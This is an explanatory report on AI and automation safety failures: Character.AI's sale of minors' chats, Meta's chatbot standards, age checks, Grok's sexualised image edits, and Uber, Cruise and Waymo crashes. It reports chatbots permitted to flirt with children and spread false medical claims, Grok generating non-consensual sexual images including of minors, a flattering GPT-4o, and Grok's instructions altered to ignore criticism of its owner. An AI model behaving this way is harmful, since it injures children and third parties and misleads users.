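The bankruptcy made the safeguards depend on whoever bought the app. In October, 40 attorneys general told the court that they would expect any buyer to, among other things, use effective age checks and remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). In November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Users had registered more than 2.1 million of those accounts as belonging to minors, according to NewsBreak's *California Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General Oppose Asset* (2026).

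On 2 December the company chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs, a new firm backed by a venture fund. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that other benefits brought the total price to about $32 million. Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Both deals needed a judge's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep the app running and would receive no accounts or data of under-18s. But that promise can only cover children whom the company has identified. The attorneys general had warned that the company may have filed some children's data as adults', so the new owner could still receive the chats of a child who gave a false birth date.

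### Meta's rules had passed a review

Character.AI was a start-up that added safeguards as problems appeared. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had written rules for its chatbots and a process for approving them. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed what some of those rules allowed.

The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, was more than 200 pages long and set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's models. Under these standards, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could tell a child that their body was "a work of art", but could not describe sexual actions to a child during role play. The standards also allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

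Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so a missing review cannot explain the failure. The reviewers may have been answering too narrow a question. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that the document defined acceptable replies, which were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Reviewers who ask what a company can tolerate will approve more than reviewers who ask whether a reply is good for a child. Nobody has published the reviewers' reasoning, so it is unclear whether they discussed children's wellbeing and accepted the risk, or barely discussed it.

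Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children, and it said they had conflicted with its broader policies. If so, several departments had missed the conflict when they reviewed the document. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argued more generally in written answers to senators that companies' own checks are not enough when profit conflicts with child safety, and that independent evaluators often find risks that companies missed or gave low priority (Torney, 2025).

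Meta and OpenAI soon announced further rules for teenagers, which *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes. Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and stop discussing self-harm with them. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

### How a company can tell who is a child

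A rule for children works only if the company knows which users are children. Companies have four main ways to find out or to hand part of the job to parents, and each has drawbacks.

| Method | Privacy | Access | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age declaration: the user enters a birth date | The company collects very little | Honest adults lose nothing | A child can lie |
| Age prediction: software estimates age from behaviour | The company analyses everyone's behaviour | Some adults lose features until they prove their age | The software misses some children and flags some adults |
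| Identity check: the user shows an ID document or their face | The company or a contractor handles sensitive images | Adults without ID, or unwilling to share it, may lose access | A child can borrow a document, and face estimates are least useful near the age limit |
| Parental controls: a parent links accounts and sets limits | Parents learn more about a child's use | The child depends on the parent's judgment | A child can open another account, and many parents never set the controls up |

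The errors of age prediction are easy to underestimate. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors. Its age-prediction software catches 95% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults as minors. It therefore flags 95 minors and 90 adults, and misses 5 minors. Almost half of the people it flags are adults, even though it is right about 90% of adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

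An app with 20 million users and the same share of minors would miss 100,000 children and flag 1.8 million adults. If the company made the classifier stricter, it might catch 99 of the 100 minors in the smaller example but flag 30% of adults. It would then catch four more children and flag 180 more adults, or 45 adults for each extra child. That may be a fair exchange if a flagged adult only has to take a selfie. It is harder to defend if they have to give a passport to a company they don't trust, or lose an account they have used for years.

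According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, Character.AI uses its own software to estimate users' ages, partly from the characters they choose, and adults it wrongly flags as minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Facial recognition and ID checks are the last resort. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but the age checks behind it drew questions, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported.

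OpenAI announced age prediction for ChatGPT in September 2025, a few weeks after the Raines sued, and began rolling it out widely in January 2026. The software estimates a user's age from the age they have stated, how long the account has existed, when they are active and how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18, and adults can correct a mistake with a selfie or an ID check. Sam Altman said the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. Adults also give up some privacy, because the software has to assess everyone.

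An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses less on ChatGPT than on Character.AI. ChatGPT's version for teenagers restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play but still allows open-ended conversation, which is Character.AI's main feature and which flagged users there lose. OpenAI can therefore flag more people with less harm to adults. But children it flags correctly can also still have long conversations, in which OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down.

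OpenAI also added parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory and voice, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. These tools help families who already know there may be a problem, but they do much less for teenagers who hide their chatbot use or whose parents are the cause of their distress.

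### Rules from outside the companies

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect minors, as Decrypt's *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* reported. Such an inquiry does not itself require a company to change its product, but the answers can support later enforcement or new rules.

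California regulated companion chatbots more directly through SB 243, a law signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

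SB 243 does not ban companion chatbots for children, so Character.AI went further than the law when it announced its ban two weeks after the signing. The law's weakness is that some duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. A second California law, AB 1043, partly addresses this from January 2027. It requires operating systems and app stores to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device account and to pass the age range to app developers, who then count as knowing it. Nobody has to verify the age entered, so a false birth date can still defeat the system.

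A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit sexual content from minors.

### Free speech, and teenagers who lose a companion

Critics of the Garcia ruling think the court put free expression at risk. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that chatbots communicate in words and that the judge was wrong to doubt that this is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, adds that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. If families can sue whenever a conversation contributes to a tragedy, companies may make chatbots avoid any dark subject, and adults would lose fiction and frank advice along with the dangerous material.

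Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, replied that a chatbot's words lack the expressive intent behind a book or a song. But readers can have a right to receive words whatever produced them, and the judge accepted that users have such a right. A stronger reply is that the lawsuit also concerned design, such as the lack of any alert when a child mentioned suicide. A company can add an alert without suppressing an idea. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so it gives teenagers no right to make Character.AI keep its chats open. It matters much more for laws such as the GUARD Act, under which the government would decide what minors may use.

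The other objection is that ending the chats could harm the teenagers who use them. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some could be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they lost an AI companion too quickly, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI reduced the daily limit in steps over four weeks, which is better than a sudden cut-off but short for somebody who has relied on a chatbot for a year. Halpern's warning is a good reason to offer those teenagers human help during the change, but a poor reason to keep the chats open, since a product that children cannot safely stop using is itself dangerous.

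A ban may also send teenagers to apps with fewer safeguards. Scott Kollins, chief medical officer of the family safety company Aura, told Decrypt that unregulated companion apps were reaching children and often changed their names to avoid scrutiny. NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* calls for other companies to follow Character.AI and restrict chatbots for minors until they can prove them safe. Teenagers would then have fewer apps to switch to, but they would also lose chatbots they use for homework or for questions they find embarrassing to ask a person. Limiting the rule to companion apps would avoid much of that loss, although a teenager can also use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as a companion.

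## Grok's image editing in January 2026: harm to people who are not customers

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also operates the social network X (formerly Twitter). Around New Year 2026, X users had Grok make millions of sexualised pictures, many of them from photographs of real women and some of children. Teenagers on Character.AI had at least chosen to use the app, but the people in these pictures were third parties who could not protect themselves by leaving. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that other people can post a picture of you or your child even if you have no account on X or Grok.

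Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. On 29 December, according to Newswav, X introduced a feature for altering real photos. A user could also reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the result publicly, where her friends and employer could see it. "Nudify" apps already made similar pictures, but their users had to find the app and then an audience. X users had both in the same place, and they could learn what to ask for by reading Grok's public replies to others.

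### How many pictures

Three groups estimated the scale. The New York Times (2026) reviewed nine days of Grok's posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of the images Grok posted publicly and used AI to help sort them (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, used Google's Gemini model to analyse images from posts that mentioned Grok (Computer Weekly, *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 2026).

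| Group | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images (41%) probably sexualised women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million of 4.6 million images (65%) sexualised men, women or children, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

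Most of the gap between the two larger estimates, 41% and 65%, comes from CCDH's decision to count men and children as well as women. CCDH put the number of sexualised images of women at almost two million, or about 43% of the total.

CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, which gives the total of 3 million. Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on that total is only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 101 sampled images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would widen it.

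CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more to the 3 million estimate than the sampling error does. CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). It did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented (Particle.news, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). Some of the pictures will have shown willing or invented people, and Musk reposted one of himself in a bikini. But the count left out everything people made privately on Grok's website and app.

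For the same reasons, the 23,000 is an estimate of sexualised images of children, not a count of illegal ones. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates this by calling it "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But some of the material does seem to have been criminal. PoliticsHome reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that traces child sexual abuse images, said it had found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, which does not address sexualised images of children wearing some clothes.

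### The incentive to keep the feature

Suppose 1,000 people each spend ten minutes making pictures of a different stranger. A company that measures success by the time people spend on its product records a gain of 10,000 minutes. That figure doesn't include the strangers' distress, and it rises if some of them open X to see what has happened or to complain. If the company removes the feature, it records a loss.

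xAI reportedly used a measure of this kind. Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and introduced a target called "user activity seconds", according to ForkLog, which was relaying an investigation by the Washington Post. Grok already had a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and videos, which Musk promoted. French prosecutors even suspect him of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. That would be much worse than neglect, and it remains a suspicion.

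OpenAI saw within days that its users disliked the flattering GPT-4o. A company gets no such signal from people who are not its customers. It faces consequences for harming them only from courts, regulators, bad publicity or the companies it depends on, such as app stores.

### What xAI and X did before launch

The best documentary evidence is X's own risk reports. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentions Grok as a risk, even though X had built the chatbot into its service. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

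There is also some on-the-record evidence of loose controls at xAI. In February 2025 an employee changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune (2025)). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but took more than a month to publish the model card, the company's report on the model, according to The Verge Today. Both episodes suggest that changes could reach the public without much review, though neither concerned images.

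The more serious claims come from unnamed people. Two told the Washington Post that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Two also said that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* also drew on documents, but it attributes both claims to people. Vergnolle credits the staffing figure to "internal documents", which makes it sound better supported than it is.

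The warnings matter more than the staffing figure. xAI's small team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, so a larger one might not have looked at image editing. If X's safety staff did warn management about this exact misuse, the company knew of the danger and launched anyway. Regulators can demand the messages in which staff reportedly gave these warnings, which could settle whether they did. UK law also requires X to update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service, but no public document shows whether it did so before 29 December.

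### User freedom and user responsibility

X held that users were responsible for what they made. Its safety team said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Salvaggio (2026), who quotes this statement, argues that Musk is culpable. Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

X has a point, because the user chooses the photo and writes the request, and a ban on revealing clothing would also stop swimwear shops and people editing their own holiday pictures. About 6% of the images in the AI Forensics study showed public figures, many of them politicians, and a mocking picture of a politician can be legitimate satire.

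The comparison with uploading is weak, though, because an uploader brings a finished picture, whereas Grok made the picture and its account published it. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, replied that "free speech is not the freedom to violate consent" (Radio Royal). Punishing users also comes after the harm and does nothing about pictures that are humiliating but legal.

A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has consented to the edit, so xAI has to decide which kind of mistake to prefer. If Grok edits a photograph to undress someone who has not consented, a stranger suffers harm that nobody can fully undo, whereas a wrong refusal leaves a customer without a picture. A company that put people first would accept many wrong refusals to prevent one such picture of an unwilling person.

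### Four restrictions in ten weeks

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. Anyone could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own website and app. Requiring payment details makes users easier to trace, but X also stood to earn money from the restriction because it was telling people to subscribe to get the feature back. Image output slowed but did not stop, according to *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026).

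On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* reports that X also blocked users in some places from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear. X announced these blocks only 16 days after it launched the editing feature, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for launching without any blocks. Making them reliable was harder, and later in January reporters could still produce such images through X and the separate Grok app.

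By 19 March xAI had restricted the image generator on Grok's website and app to subscribers. In June Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women.

### The regulators' cases

Governments in Asia acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X announced extra safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February. A national block is crude because it also cuts off harmless users, but the company loses users at once, which gives it a direct business reason to protect people who are not its customers.

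The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). But the Online Safety Act does not cover images that a person generates alone with a chatbot, so Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for making them (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

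By 14 October, after nine months, the case was still open with no provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The only change that Ofcom described as a response to its own findings was X's fix for a flaw that let accounts see some pornography without passing an age check. Ofcom noted that this flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. After the fix, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography and concentrated on illegal content.

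In January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal Grok documents until the end of 2026 (The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*) and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk did not attend when they summoned him in April. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken privacy law.

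In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and on 23 January 35 attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over explicit pictures of her. Three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore sued in March. Plaintiffs also make the unproven allegations that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails" and trained Grok on child abuse material.

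### The EU ban, and whether Grok's design changed

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists the three parts of the ban: a company may not sell a system for this purpose, nobody may use one for it, and a company may not put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from generating such material. The third part matters most for Grok because it also covers general-purpose image generators. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises the makers of such generators to filter training data and check both requests and finished images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

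Most of xAI's restrictions limited who could use the feature, or where. The block of 14 January changed what Grok's account would do, but it did not cover every way of accessing the same model, and xAI has not shown that it retrained the model. The EU rule requires more, since a paywall still lets anyone who pays make such an image.

The EU ban may still miss much of what happened in January. It covers depictions of an identifiable person's "intimate body parts" and sexually explicit acts (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)), so it may not cover pictures of women in bikinis, such as the one of Sweden's deputy prime minister that was among the images behind the outcry.

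On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). If regulators accept a filter on one way of accessing the model as a "reasonable" measure, xAI may not have to change much more.

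## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

When driverless cars fail badly, they injure people on public roads, and police, insurers and regulators record the injuries. Many of those at risk are third parties such as pedestrians, who have no say over robotaxis, just as the women in Grok's pictures had no say over Grok. An Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, and a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged another woman in 2023. Both programmes have since ended. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities and publishes detailed data on its crashes.

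### Uber: the safeguards missing in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them.

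The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

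The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the crash altogether, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and steered too late, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

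Uber had weakened several safeguards, mostly for practical reasons.

| Safeguard | Before the crash | Reason | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber switched it off while its software drove | The two radars could interfere, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands | Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on |
| Second operator | Uber removed this person in autumn 2017 | A tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more cars | Uber put two people in each car |
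| Hard braking by Uber's software | It waited one second, and did not act merely to soften a crash | Fewer false alarms | It acts at once, even if it can only soften the crash |
| Checks on operators | Supervisors rarely watched the in-car video | Uber gave none | A camera detects inattention, sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |

Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking turned on. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber solved the radar problem within nine months of the crash, so the obstacle had been engineering time.

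Uber's managers also had warnings about distracted operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Research had long shown that people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. But the group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who ran the tests, also had to judge whether they were safe.

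The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's lax supervision and the unsafe crossing by the pedestrian, who may have been under the influence of drugs. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

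That seems fair, because a lapse by one operator was foreseeable and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed it. After the crash, Uber stopped all road testing, set up a separate safety department and resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

### Cruise: what the regulators did not hear

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that a technical review found the car could not have predicted the first collision.

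The next day Cruise met officials from the mayor's office, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to The Verge Today's *Cruise pedestrian dragging video driverless report*. Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging. In three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Some regulators heard in early messages only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to Fortune (2024).

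Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It blamed failed leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). But it said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

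That finding warrants caution. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

Telling officials about the dragging would have brought Cruise bad publicity and perhaps a pause in service, but keeping quiet did the company much more harm. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned the next month. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

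### Why test driving cannot prove safety in advance

A company that put safety strictly first might want proof that its cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do before deploying them. This proof would take an enormous amount of driving because deaths are so rare, with an American average of about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

1. The chance of a death in any one mile is *r* = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000.
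2. The chance of a mile without a death is 1 − *r*. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).
3. For 95% confidence, *n* must be so large that a car as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. So e^(−*rn*) = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3.0.
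5. So *n* = 3.0 ÷ *r*, or about 275 million miles.

In 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, the required 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. A single death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that they were safer at all. The software would also keep changing during that time, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

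Less serious harms are easier to measure because they happen more often, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for its cities.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
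| Death (American average) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Developers therefore use injuries as a guide to deaths, which works only if the car has no unusual way of killing people.

Testing on public roads also exposes people to the danger that the tests are meant to measure. A human supervisor reduces the risk but can fail, as happened in Tempe. The usual answer is to start with a few cars and add more as the evidence improves. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument that such "confidence bootstrapping" is unavoidable, along with a method for limiting the risk at each step.

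Tests before launch are better at showing that a car is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an independent assessment of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They did not need millions of miles of driving to see that it was not ready. It showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

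Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that launching driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting until they are much safer. This is a serious objection to demanding proof of safety first, since people die on the roads every day. But it assumes that the cars are already safer, which the developer cannot yet show. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a small early comparison in San Francisco, found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers, while Cruise's, which California had also allowed to keep operating, crashed considerably more often.

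### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo argues in its safety case that its cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The company says it breaks this claim down by type of hazard, covering the vehicle's design, its driving and how the company runs the service. For each type, it sets acceptance criteria, then checks the evidence against them before release. It repeats the assessment for every new version of the software.

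Suppose one criterion concerned cyclists who appear from behind a parked van. Engineers could simulate thousands of these encounters and compare the car's collisions with a human driver's, but the result would depend heavily on which driver they chose. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) warned that almost any car would look safe beside drivers at their worst, so Waymo sought a benchmark based on a normally safe driver. The company now also compares its cars with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard.

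Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such simulations offer some evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen, but they cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

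Outside auditors have examined parts of Waymo's work, and one audit found that its remote assistance, in which a car can request guidance from a person, followed the industry's best practices. But Waymo still writes its own acceptance criteria, so its safety case gives the public less assurance than a test set by a regulator would.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. To compare them with human drivers, Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and human crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

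The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from Waymo's published counts.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

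The first range is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, or 1% to 15% of 58.

These are Waymo's own figures, produced with peer-reviewed methods. The latest peer-reviewed comparison Waymo lists appeared in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury insurance claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The reinsurer Swiss Re made that comparison with Waymo, so it was not fully independent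 either.

Even without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. More importantly, the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the record does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Waymo's cars also drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

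Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles calculated above, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on the average death rate across all kinds of American roads.

### School buses, floods and closed freeways

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. Nobody was hurt, so these cases don't appear in Waymo's injury rates.

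The cause was a conflict between stopping for children and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, both reasonable aims. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up these vehicles, including school buses. According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The software weighed stopping for children against other aims, although the law requires cars to stop regardless.

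The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have protected the children at once, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. Waymo relied on new software instead. Its chief safety officer said that updates finished by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district counted at least five more violations after the updates, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

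In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the fault. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can usually carry out a recall through a software update, and this one took no cars off the road. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

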